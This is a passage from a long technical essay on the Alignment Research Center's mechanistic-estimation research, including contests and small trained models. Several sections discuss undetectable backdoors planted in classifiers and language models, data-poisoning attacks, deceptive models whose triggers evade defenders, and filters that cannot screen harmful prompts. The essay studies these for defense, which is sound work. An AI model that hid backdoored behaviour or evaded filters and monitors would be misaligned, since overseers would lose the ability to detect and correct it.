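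Fortnow expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails on some problem, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and he sees no good approach to that. A commenter replied that people could once have said the same about the densest way to stack spheres, where a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement. Mathematicians eventually proved Kepler's conjecture about that problem with techniques that did not exist when he posed it.

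Fortnow has underestimated AI before, which is a reason for caution about such forecasts. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in and checking the details of his proofs. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) admits that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. The VP ≠ VNP proofs also did not use Geometric Complexity Theory, the program researchers had built for a closely related question, so the lack of a promising approach is now weaker evidence that a proof is far off. But VP ≠ VNP concerns circuits that only add and multiply, which are more limited than general algorithms, and refuting ARC's conjecture would require proving more than P ≠ NP.

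No AI prover, however capable, can settle the no-coincidence conjecture from the axioms of ZFC if the conjecture is independent of them. ARC's example of the uneven split between two kinds of primes illustrates a milder version of the problem. The classic proof of the split relies on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove that hypothesis in November 2026. But the classic proof also assumes that certain numbers connected with the primes have no unexpected arithmetic relations, which is another claim about a lack of structure.

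### Relying on unproved statements

Complexity theorists have long relied on assumptions they cannot prove. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow defended this practice because the field had no tools for proving strong limits on algorithms without such assumptions. He said that some of them, including the Unique Games Conjecture and the strong exponential-time hypothesis, might be false, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

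Ten years later, AI had proved the first and refuted the second, along with the ordinary exponential-time hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables. So an assumption can be widely accepted for years and still be false. This refutation may do little practical damage, since Fortnow expects that the new algorithm will never beat the solvers people already use. But Aaronson expects some of the coming AI-discovered algorithms to break cryptosystems now in use.

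How much ARC needs a proof depends on the conjecture. A proof of the no-coincidence conjecture would supply a usable verifier only if it constructed one. A proof of the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle (MSP) would be more directly useful, because ARC relies on that version's guarantee instead of checking the advice. Without a proof, developers can compare the estimates with random sampling for common events, but for very rare catastrophes they must rely on the theory or on the estimates having been accurate for less rare events.

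### What ARC can hand over to AI

ARC has changed its plans because of AI provers. Its researchers and visitors spent about a person-year on the strengthened MSP before an OpenAI model refuted it. Hilton and colleagues call this "a strategic mistake, even ex ante", mainly because ARC could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure to prepare for more capable systems.

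In an essay on the future of mathematics, Hilton predicts that AI will probably be superhuman at purely formal problems before the end of the decade. He does not expect it to solve all of them at once. For example, even a superintelligent system could not immediately prove that chess is a draw, because there are too many positions to search.

ARC cannot give AI systems the MSP itself in the same way, because "mechanistic" has no formal definition yet and the principle is trivial without it. Even after the counterexample, ARC sometimes finds it useful to give AI systems the formal target of strictly beating sampling, but a person has to judge whether the resulting estimator is mechanistic.

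ARC ran into the same difficulty when it designed a public contest for estimating the average outputs of neural networks. ARC encourages entrants to use language models and scores their programs on accuracy within a computation limit. The contest uses networks with random weights. Hilton explained that with trained networks, entrants could use a lot of computation beforehand to fit a statistical predictor to many examples, and a mechanistic method would have trouble beating that predictor.

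## Whether the hard cases are relevant to trained models

Some critics grant that hard cases exist and see no reason to care about them. Their argument has two premises:

- Worst-case claims about networks are false or intractable only because of contrived networks, which somebody designed to be hard to analyze.
- Ordinary training does not produce such networks.

Some critics conclude that we can learn nothing about real models from the conjectures or from refutations of them. ARC has raised the same objection to its own work. One of its impossibility proofs relies on an elaborate cryptographic construction, and ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* says that ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything so precise.

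The conclusion is too strong even if both premises are true, because a proof about all networks would cover the trained ones. Critics can fairly say only that such a proof is harder than necessary. They have a stronger case against refutations, which may depend on networks that nobody will train.

### Contrived networks and obfuscation

Hardness proofs rely on contrived networks. The three-unit-wide networks in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, for example, consist of special-purpose parts that read the digits of the input one at a time while keeping the input available. But theorists use such networks because they can prove things about them, and the proofs don't show that the same problems are easy for other networks.

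Obfuscated networks are the most troublesome for ARC. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can perfectly obfuscate every program, so cryptographers work with a weaker notion called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same length and always give the same output, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. For example, one program might add the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, while the other uses the formula n(n + 1)/2. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions.

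An analyst studies finished weights to learn how a network reaches its outputs, and obfuscation removes that information. Since networks can carry out any fixed-length computation, someone could in principle write an obfuscated program into a network's weights.

However, this doesn't refute the matching sampling principle (MSP) for all networks, because the MSP requires only that good advice exists. The original program is normally much shorter than its obfuscated version, so it can serve as advice, and the estimator doesn't have to check that the advice is honest. If the original program has a good explanation, so does the obfuscated one. Obfuscation does threaten any plan that requires extracting the explanation from the finished weights.

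### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on held-out data, but the company may have planted a backdoor that approves any customer who changes the last few digits of the requested amount. The paper proves two theorems about whether the bank can detect such a backdoor.

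If secure digital signatures exist, a company that supplies a bank with any classifier can hide a backdoor in it, provided the bank can run the classifier but can't read its code. Nobody without the company's secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. Seeing some applications doctored to trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone without the key produce new ones.

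In the other theorem, the bank sees all the weights and the training data. The theorem covers two simple kinds of model: networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU units, and classifiers trained on "random Fourier features", which are random wave-shaped functions of the input. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient algorithm can tell the result from a clean model, assuming that certain problems are hard, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices.

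These theorems also limit our ability to certify that a classifier is robust. Suppose a training method always produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, there would be a second classifier that was vulnerable on every input, and no efficient test could distinguish it from the robust one.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out a weakness in the lattice-based version of the backdoor from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors*. An attacker without the key can efficiently do better than the company can with it, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives the company no special power.

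*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) extends this line of work to filters, which are separate programs that screen a language model's prompts or answers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In some settings, screening the answers is also intractable.

### When a defender can win

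A defender may not need to find the backdoor in advance. It could be enough to notice when an input activates it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution over inputs and an original function from an agreed class.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class. It must differ from the original on the trigger, and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
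4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which one had the backdoor.

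A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor changes, is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters, so in a network with a billion parameters the backdoor would have to change well under one input in a billion. To win, the defender trains several new models on the suspect model's outputs, using so few examples for each that they probably include none of the changed inputs. The defender then flags the given input if most of the new models disagree with the suspect model on it.

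ARC thinks deceptive models fall within this range, because training would encounter and remove any bad behavior that was more common. But it doubts the strategy would work on them. A deceptive model's triggers are not random, and learning a new model from scratch could produce the same deception.

Whether a defender with limited computing power can succeed depends on the class of functions. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, an efficient defense also exists. Polynomial-size circuits have no efficient defense, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. In ARC's construction, the two circuits differ on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs, and an efficient defender who reads the code does barely better than chance.

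Decision trees fall between these cases, and reading the mechanism works well for them. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about single input bits until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. With uniformly random inputs, a run reaches a given leaf 40 questions down about once in a trillion times. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in a billion can end at that depth or deeper. An attacker who wants to change the answer on the trigger and almost nowhere else needs a deep leaf, so the defender can run the tree once on each input and flag any that reaches one.

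Thomas Read found a logical formula on which a similar test fails. The formula agrees with "the last two bits are both 1" on every input but one, yet every combination of incoming values occurs at each of its gates at least an eighth of the time, so there is nothing unusual for the test to flag. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the hidden case. The example is contrived, but it needs no cryptography, which suggests that rare behavior can be hard to spot even when nothing as precise as an obfuscator has hidden it.

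### The simplex precedent

The natural precedent for the second premise is the simplex method, which is fast in practice even though Klee and Minty contrived problems that make it very slow. The constraints of a linear program enclose a many-sided solid, and the method moves along its edges from corner to corner, improving the objective as it goes. Klee and Minty's problems are slightly distorted cubes on which the method can visit an enormous number of corners (a cube in 100 dimensions has about 10³⁰). On real problems, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the problem's size.

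In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers proved that the simplex method is fast on average over random linear programs. This did not satisfactorily explain its speed in practice, because real linear programs don't look random. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, quote Alan Edelman's warning against confusing a random matrix with a "typical" one. They let an adversary pick any linear program, then add a little Gaussian noise of size σ to every number in it. The expected running time of a version of the simplex method is then polynomial in the problem's size and 1/σ. A bad case can therefore exist, but most programs close to it are easy.

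*Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) gives the original bound as proportional to σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶ for d variables and n constraints. For 100 variables, 200 constraints and σ = 0.01, that is about 10³⁶⁸ steps, far more than the number of corners of the cube. The paper's own bound, σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4), gives about 60 million. Both figures leave out constant factors.

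Even the improved theory may not explain why the simplex method works. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black et al., 2025) notes that in most practical linear programs fewer than 0.1% of the entries are nonzero, whereas the noise added in smoothed analysis makes all of them nonzero. If the noise changes only the nonzero entries, a common version of the method still takes exponentially many steps on Klee and Minty's cubes. Smoothed analysis also gives better guarantees with more noise, but solver manuals tell users to enter their data as precisely as possible.

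So users were right to rely on the simplex method for decades without a good explanation. But they could see when it failed, because the program didn't finish. A network with a hidden rare behavior can pass every test until the trigger appears, so a long record of good results is weaker evidence for a network than for the simplex method.

### What a similar account of training would need

A theorem that supported the second premise in the same way would have to state that ordinary training almost always finds weights that are easy to analyze. It would have to specify the source of randomness. The obvious candidate is the random starting weights, which the theorem would have to restrict in some way. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent, from a specially built starting point that doesn't depend on what the network has to learn,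 can emulate any efficient learning algorithm. The premise therefore has to be limited to gradient descent from the kind of starting point that developers use.

Another option is to add noise to the weights, as Spielman and Teng did with linear programs. In the related problem of learning a hidden network from examples, noisy weights make efficient learning possible for networks with one hidden layer when the inputs follow a bell curve. But *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) shows that at depth three the problem stays hard despite the noise, under an unproved hardness assumption. An analyst who has the weights faces an easier task than someone who sees only examples, so this result doesn't rule out a theory of network analysis based on noisy weights. It does mean that a little noise doesn't always remove the hardness. Further training doesn't always remove hard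 cases either, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive it.

The theorem's assumptions should also match what people observe. Bach and colleagues read textbooks, source code and manuals and interviewed developers of simplex software, then settled on assumptions, and then tried to prove a bound. They warn against first proving a bound in terms of convenient quantities and then looking for reasons why those quantities should be small. Applying their approach to neural networks would mean first measuring which regularities trained weights have. That is harder than for the simplex method because architectures and training recipes change so often.

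### Planted and unplanned structure

The backdoor theorems mostly concern a trainer who wants to hide something. Such a trainer can choose the random numbers or write the weights directly. Nobody does this in ordinary training, and whatever the network learns has to come from its data.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that backdoors are much harder to hide when they are planted through data. Here the attacker controls only the labels of some training examples and wants the model to misbehave whenever an input satisfies a secret rule. Any procedure that installs the rule from a certain number of labeled examples also learns the rule from that many examples, so a defender who has as many can run it again and recover the rule. The attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

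Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction began to succeed together. When the rule contained a key believed to be cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

This supports the second premise, but it covers less than critics need. The defender must already have a representative set of labeled triggers, and Kaneko doesn't show how to get one. The theorem also covers only rules that the training labels express. A model isn't following such a rule when reasoning it developed during training leads it to behave badly on inputs unlike any in its training data.

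Bogdanov and colleagues provide evidence against the premise. Their networks take whole numbers as inputs and have a first layer of fixed random weights that compresses n numbers into m. The later layers can be anything, as long as small changes in their input cause small but not vanishing changes in their output. For every efficient way of training such networks, a dishonest trainer can generate the first layer in a way that also produces a secret list of numbers z. Adding z to any input leaves the network's output almost unchanged. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm that lacks z can find any two inputs whose outputs are nearly that close.

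The honest and dishonest networks are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power is little help in telling them apart. The best possible test has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, or roughly 10% for a hundredfold compression. Most honest networks must therefore also contain pairs of very different inputs that they confuse, even though nobody planted them, and these pairs can't be found efficiently.

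The second premise therefore doesn't hold for every reasonable way of training a network. It is less clear how much this matters. A frozen random first layer is a legitimate design, but developers don't build large language models this way. The hidden pairs come from the random starting weights, not from training. They are also unsurprising, because a layer that compresses its input this much must map many different inputs to almost the same output. By ARC's standards they need no special explanation, and they have little effect on the network's average behavior, so they don't threaten the MSP.

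Earlier backdoors for language models are easier to dismiss as contrived. For example, Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction that uses indistinguishability obfuscation and requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits.

ARC argues informally that a trained network could become obfuscated in a looser sense without anyone planning it, and that most trained networks remain largely obfuscated to the people who study them. But being unreadable to people is a much weaker property than resisting every efficient algorithm, and ARC doesn't need people to read its explanations. Full cryptographic obfuscation is very unlikely to arise by accident. It is still an open question whether training produces structure that is merely too hard for the available methods, and the theorems on backdoors don't settle this.

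### Watching structure form

ARC's main reply doesn't depend on whether the hard cases are relevant to trained models. A network's structure might be hard to find in its finished weights, but a developer can watch it form during training. In ARC's circuit construction, the attacker uses a secret key to make the backdoor, and a defender who has the key can easily detect the trigger. ARC hopes that a record of training would help a defender of a trained network in the same way, and the "train and explain" version of the MSP is a precise statement of this hope.

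Ideally, the explanation incorporates whatever the model learns as the model learns it. If a model learns that a chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer, the explanation would include this fact too. An estimate of the risk of catastrophe would then account for any plan that relies on it. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center, cryptography suggests that extracting all such facts from the finished model would be infeasible.

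ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that updating an explanation as a network trains might not take too much computation. In a simplified version of training, small random changes to the weights are tried, and those that reduce the error are kept. If we already have a good explanation of the network, and each change to the weights requires a change to the explanation that is no larger, then a random search for the new explanation should take no longer than the search for the new weights. ARC finds it plausible that the same holds for gradient descent.

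The assumption about size isn't quite right. ARC's counterexample is the Game of Life, in which simple rules decide which cells on a grid live or die. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but a correlation between distant cells might be due to a moving pattern of 250 cells. An explanation that describes the pattern would be longer than the rules. ARC answers that such a pattern can cause a noticeable correlation only if it often arises by chance, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should also find it.

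This makes the conjecture plausible, but one example is weak support, and ARC says it has no strong argument for the worst case. ARC also points out that failure here might indicate a deeper problem, because if nobody can efficiently explain why a model expects to see safe people on camera, it may also be infeasible to train a classifier that separates real safety from camera tampering, even with perfect labels. Even if the worst case is hopeless, the research could still yield explanation methods that work on the models people actually train.

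Watching the training run is less useful against a malicious trainer. In the stronger theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, the company can reveal all the random numbers it used, and the backdoor remains undetectable because the numbers look random. A bank that replays the whole training run will see nothing unusual. To detect the backdoor, it would need to know how the company generated the numbers. The explainer in ARC's formal version receives the true random seed, which solves the problem in theory. In practice, the bank could supply the random numbers itself, or have several servers generate them jointly so that one honest server is enough. It would also need proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm. These measures fail if the bank depends on the company's expertise to choose the algorithm. A developer that trains its own model and draws its own random numbers doesn't have this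 problem.

### Typical of some other distribution

ARC's second reply is that it hopes to treat exceptional weights as typical draws from another distribution. This relies on the idea of sophistication. An object's sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the object looks like a random member. A random string has almost no sophistication, because "it's random" describes everything important about it.

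A typical object can still be hard. An obfuscator is an efficient random process, so an obfuscated network is a typical draw from the obfuscator's output. *Average-Case Complexity* presents a more general result, proved by Li and Vitányi, about the universal distribution, which gives each string a probability that halves with every additional bit in its shortest description. Under this distribution, solving a problem well on average is as hard as solving it in the worst case. If ARC allows every possible distribution, it gains nothing by recasting the worst case as an average case.

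ARC can avoid this result by considering only distributions that an efficient process can sample from, which include realistic training runs. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) describes a theorem by Antunes and Fortnow about problems that are easy on average for every such distribution. Under an additional assumption, the time such a problem takes on a particular input is at most exponential in the difference between the length of the shortest program that produces the input quickly and the length of the shortest program that produces it at all. For a trained network, this difference may well be modest if "quickly" allows as much time as the training run took.

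The theorem supports ARC less than it seems to, because it starts from a problem that is easy on average for *every* efficient process, including obfuscators. Cryptography depends on such problems being hard. ARC therefore can't rely on typicality alone and also needs information about how the particular network was produced, such as the seed. The two replies seem to be parts of one idea, and ARC suspects they are connected but says it doesn't fully understand how.

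### Impossibility theorems about alignment

Anyone who dismisses worst-case guarantees as irrelevant has to be equally skeptical of worst-case impossibility theorems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites one such theorem, published by Ayushi Agarwal in 2026. Agarwal proved that deciding whether a system has a given nontrivial alignment property on all possible inputs is NP-hard for feedforward networks, and that no algorithm can decide this for architectures that can run arbitrary programs.

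Großmann uses such results to argue that alignment is "not solvable" in general, but also acknowledges that they are worst-case results and don't make every restricted system hard to verify. A developer needs to check one trained model, and Agarwal's theorem leaves open whether that model is a hard case. People have verified particular networks even though the general problem is NP-hard. Großmann cites a 2017 paper by Guy Katz and colleagues to show that checking simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. That paper mainly presents a solver for such checks, which Katz and colleagues ran on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions.

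The same caution applies to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). It proves that no checker can be infallible, complete and fast, but its result for fixed finite systems is about the worst case.

Someone who takes the worst case seriously has to accept these impossibility theorems as limits on what a general procedure can do. ARC accepts its own result on circuits as such a limit, and responds by giving the defender more information. A critic who cares only about typical trained models can set aside both the guarantees and the impossibility theorems. But a critic can't consistently reject ARC's conjectures because they cover contrived networks and then cite Agarwal's theorem as evidence that nobody can verify the models that companies train.

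An impossibility theorem could avoid this criticism by covering the networks that ordinary training produces. The result of Bogdanov and colleagues comes closest, because it applies to most random first layers and to every efficient way of training the rest of the network. Critics would have to object to its restrictions on the architecture, or argue that what it shows to be hidden is only modestly important.

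## What has been achieved on random and trained networks

ARC has tried to build mechanistic estimators for networks with random weights, networks with one trained layer, and small, fully trained networks. Its results get weaker in that order.

### Intersections of half-spaces

The first problem was to estimate what fraction of all directions in n-dimensional space lies in k random half-spaces at once. Each half-space is defined by a random direction and contains every point on that direction's side of a flat boundary through the origin. The fraction equals the probability that a one-layer ReLU network outputs only zeros. It depends on the angles between the k random directions, so 2⁻ᵏ is only a first guess. With two half-spaces, the fraction is 1/4 if their directions are at right angles and 1/3 if they are 60 degrees apart.

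The method in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* handles the half-spaces one at a time. It starts with the constant function 1, multiplies it by a function that is 1 inside the first half-space and 0 outside, and replaces the product with the closest low-degree polynomial. It repeats this for each remaining half-space, then calculates the average of the final polynomial exactly. The degree d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ is at most the number of samples allowed, where n is the number of dimensions. In 100 dimensions, 10,000 samples allow degree 2 and a million allow degree 3.

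Speed was the difficult part. Fitting a polynomial with 10,000 coefficients by ordinary regression takes about 100 million steps per half-space, whereas sampling takes about a million. ARC matched the speed of sampling by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other when their inputs follow a bell curve.

Similar methods work for random logical formulas and for the permanent of a random matrix of +1s and −1s. As of late 2025, ARC had no general solution for half-spaces whose directions come from a lopsided bell curve. It also listed half-spaces chosen by a learning algorithm as an open problem.

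### Cumulant propagation

For wide random multilayer networks, ARC uses cumulant propagation. Cumulants are summary statistics for a group of random quantities. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how three or more quantities vary together beyond what the covariances imply. These are all zero for a joint bell curve, so a few low-order cumulants describe a distribution close to that shape well.

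Wu and colleagues take the weights of one particular network and estimate its average output over bell-curve inputs without running it once. Their algorithm chooses a maximum order K and then works forward:

1. For the inputs, every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and every other cumulant is 0.
2. When the network multiplies by a grid of weights, each new value is a weighted sum of old ones. Its mean is the same weighted sum of the old means, and the higher cumulants follow similar exact rules.
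3. When the network applies an activation function, the algorithm approximates that function with a polynomial. It chooses the polynomial that fits best under a bell curve with the unit's estimated mean and variance, and uses its coefficients to estimate the new cumulants.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 for every layer, it returns the estimated means of the outputs.

In an example of step 3, two units have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ = 0.1 before a ReLU. Afterwards each has mean 1/√(2π), about 0.399, and their covariance is ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + …. The first two terms sum to 0.0258, and the rest add less than a millionth. Correlations between different units in a random network of width n are typically around 1/√n, or 1/16 for a width of 256, so a few terms are enough to approximate the covariance.

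The same series is much less accurate for a unit's variance, which is its covariance with itself. Here ρ = 1, and the first two terms give 0.330 instead of the true 0.341. That 3% error does not shrink as the network gets wider. ARC's algorithm therefore uses a separate, more precise calculation for cumulants in which a unit appears more than once. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped shrinking with width and the method could no longer match sampling on wide networks.

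With the corrections, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Raising K takes much more computation, because a layer of 256 units has 256 means, about 65,000 covariances and about 17 million third-order cumulants. A compressed way of storing the highest-order cumulants cuts the running time by a factor of about n. Wu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed depth and a small enough error target, the compressed version needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and leaves out constants that grow with depth.

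Those constants mattered in tests at width 256. The compressed versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four, but with eight they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. Going from two layers to eight multiplies that bound by 4 when K is 1, but by 256 when K is 4.

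These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In ARC's current code, minor steps that barely affect the count take up most of the actual running time.

The method has the most to offer for safety in estimating the probability of rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test for whether a value exceeds 3, so that the average output became a probability. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or about one in 570,000. It beat every baseline until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

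Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a network. A small random network served as the teacher, and a narrower student network learned to imitate it by following the gradient of the estimated error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the student's weights stop being random as it learns, and the method has good guarantees only for random weights.

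### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Even for random networks, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) methods fail as depth grows. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invited the public to improve on them. Entrants wrote a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of each unit. They could use any method, including sampling.

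AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, scored each program by its mean squared error on the final layer, multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget it used. Any fraction below one half counted as one half, so that an inaccurate program could not win by using very little compute. A program that went over budget on a network was scored as if it had predicted all zeros for that network.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
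|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Layers divided by width | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Budget per network, in arithmetic operations | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Approximate number of runs this would pay for | 65,000 | 65,000 |
| Prizes | $50,000 | $100,000 |

ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, but the best-performing methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organizers then made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive. They also banned compiled code and anything else that performed computation outside the official counter.

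The Phase 1 entry *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a variation of sampling that runs every network on the same fixed set of inputs, spaced so evenly that averages over the set are exact for polynomials up to degree 5. The entry scored 4.2 times better than a plain sampling reference. A factor of about 2.7 came from lower error, and the rest came from using only about 64% of the budget. Because the inputs are chosen without using the weights, the method is much closer to quasi-Monte Carlo than to a mechanistic estimate.

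It is unclear how typical this entry was. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey of the published methods, cites a participant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. The contest paid for high scores whether or not anyone explained them.

Phase 2 closed on October 17, 2026, with winners due in mid-November according to one participant. The Phase 1 outcome counts against the expectation that mechanistic methods would win at a depth of 32. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs* had already listed large depth as an open problem. The outcome doesn't contradict ARC's theorem, which fixes the depth and lets the width grow. Phase 2 uses the same ratio of depth to width as the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues beat sampling, which makes it a fairer test of cumulant propagation than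 Phase 1 but a less demanding test of the general claim.

### Networks with a trained second layer

ARC's first serious attempt at learned weights, also described in *Competing with sampling*, uses a network with one very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random, and ARC trains only the weights v that combine the hidden units into a single value. The network then applies a final activation function to the combined value, which ARC calls f. In the harder version of the problem, v can be anything.

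Cumulant propagation can fail here because it drops the high-order cumulants. In a random network these are small, since contributions from many units have random signs and mostly cancel. But if v is trained or chosen by an adversary, the contributions can add up instead of cancelling.

Suppose, for instance, that v makes f equal to the product of four of the inputs. Then f has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard bell curve, but its fourth-order cumulant is 78 instead of 0. An estimator that tracked only means and variances would predict an average of 0.40 after a final ReLU, while the true average is 0.20.

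ARC's replacement relies on approximating f with a polynomial in the inputs. When this polynomial is written in terms of Hermite polynomials, its coefficients of degree d fill a d-dimensional table, which ARC named after the Hebrew letter shin (ש). These tables are the advice. In the example, the degree-4 table would have nonzero entries only for the four inputs in the product, so it would give the estimator exactly the structure that means and variances miss. With 10 inputs, the tables up to degree 4 contain about 11,000 numbers, which is short compared with v if the hidden layer has 100,000 units. ARC believes an explainer could learn the tables while gradient descent trains v.

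The estimator still has to turn the tables into an average. Each cumulant of f is an infinite sum over ways of linking copies of the tables together. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has time to approximate the sum by brute force. Otherwise it needs a way to recognize and skip negligible terms, a problem ARC had only partly solved in November 2025. The random tensor contractions in ARC's December 2026 results involve the same kind of linked tables, but with random entries. Wu and colleagues still called learned networks a key challenge in their May 2026 paper.

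Even a complete solution would cover only networks with one hidden layer, where the first layer stays random and the inputs follow a normal distribution.

### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny, fully trained models, as test cases. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. ARC has spent by far the most time on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list.

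These models are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time. The model keeps a few hidden values. At each step it combines them with the new number, using the same weights every time, and applies a ReLU. After the last number, it computes a score for each position and picks the position with the highest score.

| Hidden units | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate of the accuracy |
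|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Far cheaper than sampling |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly as good as sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built an idealized version of the smallest model by hand to show how it works. After the model reads the first number, x₀, one hidden unit holds the positive part of x₀ and the other holds the negative part. When the model reads the second number, x₁, the weights subtract each number from the other, so the units hold the positive parts of x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁. Whichever unit is above zero indicates which number is smaller.

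The trained model does almost the same thing, but two of its weight combinations that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048. As a result, it gives the wrong answer on about one in 13,000 inputs, all of them cases where the two numbers are nearly equal. ARC worked this out with a few calculations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

ARC checked every region in which the model's output is a linear function of its inputs. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so this approach soon becomes impossible. For the 32-parameter model, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights, and it thinks it more or less understands the result.

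ARC found that two of the 16 hidden units in the 432-parameter model track the largest number so far. One holds the maximum before the latest number, and the other holds how much the latest number raised it. A third unit holds how far the latest number falls below the maximum, and two more rely on maxima that leave out one earlier number. Leaving a number out is useful because removing the largest number from a list makes the second-largest the new maximum, while removing any other number leaves the maximum unchanged. In the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out the 9 gives a maximum of 7, and leaving out either of the others gives 9. ARC used this idea to build a 22-unit model by hand that is 99% accurate.

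The trained model has too few units to be a copy of that design. Most of its other 11 units have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to units in the handmade model. The descriptions of the first five are also approximate, and their errors add up. So ARC partly understands how the model works but cannot use that understanding to produce a competitive estimate of how often the model is right. ARC's researchers would consider such an estimate a major research breakthrough.

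ARC issued this as a public challenge in January 2026. To keep a method from scoring well by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights many times and averaging the method's error over the noisy models. Later that year, Christiano described explaining the AlgZoo models as a huge milestone that ARC had not yet reached.

A contest participant has since reported computing the 432-parameter model's accuracy exactly from its weights, but the code is private. The reported figure matches a Monte Carlo result to six decimal places. An independent Monte Carlo estimate would normally come that close to the exact value only if it sampled more than 100 billion inputs. It seems more likely that the method sorts the errors found in a sample by cause, which would be useful but is not what ARC asked for.

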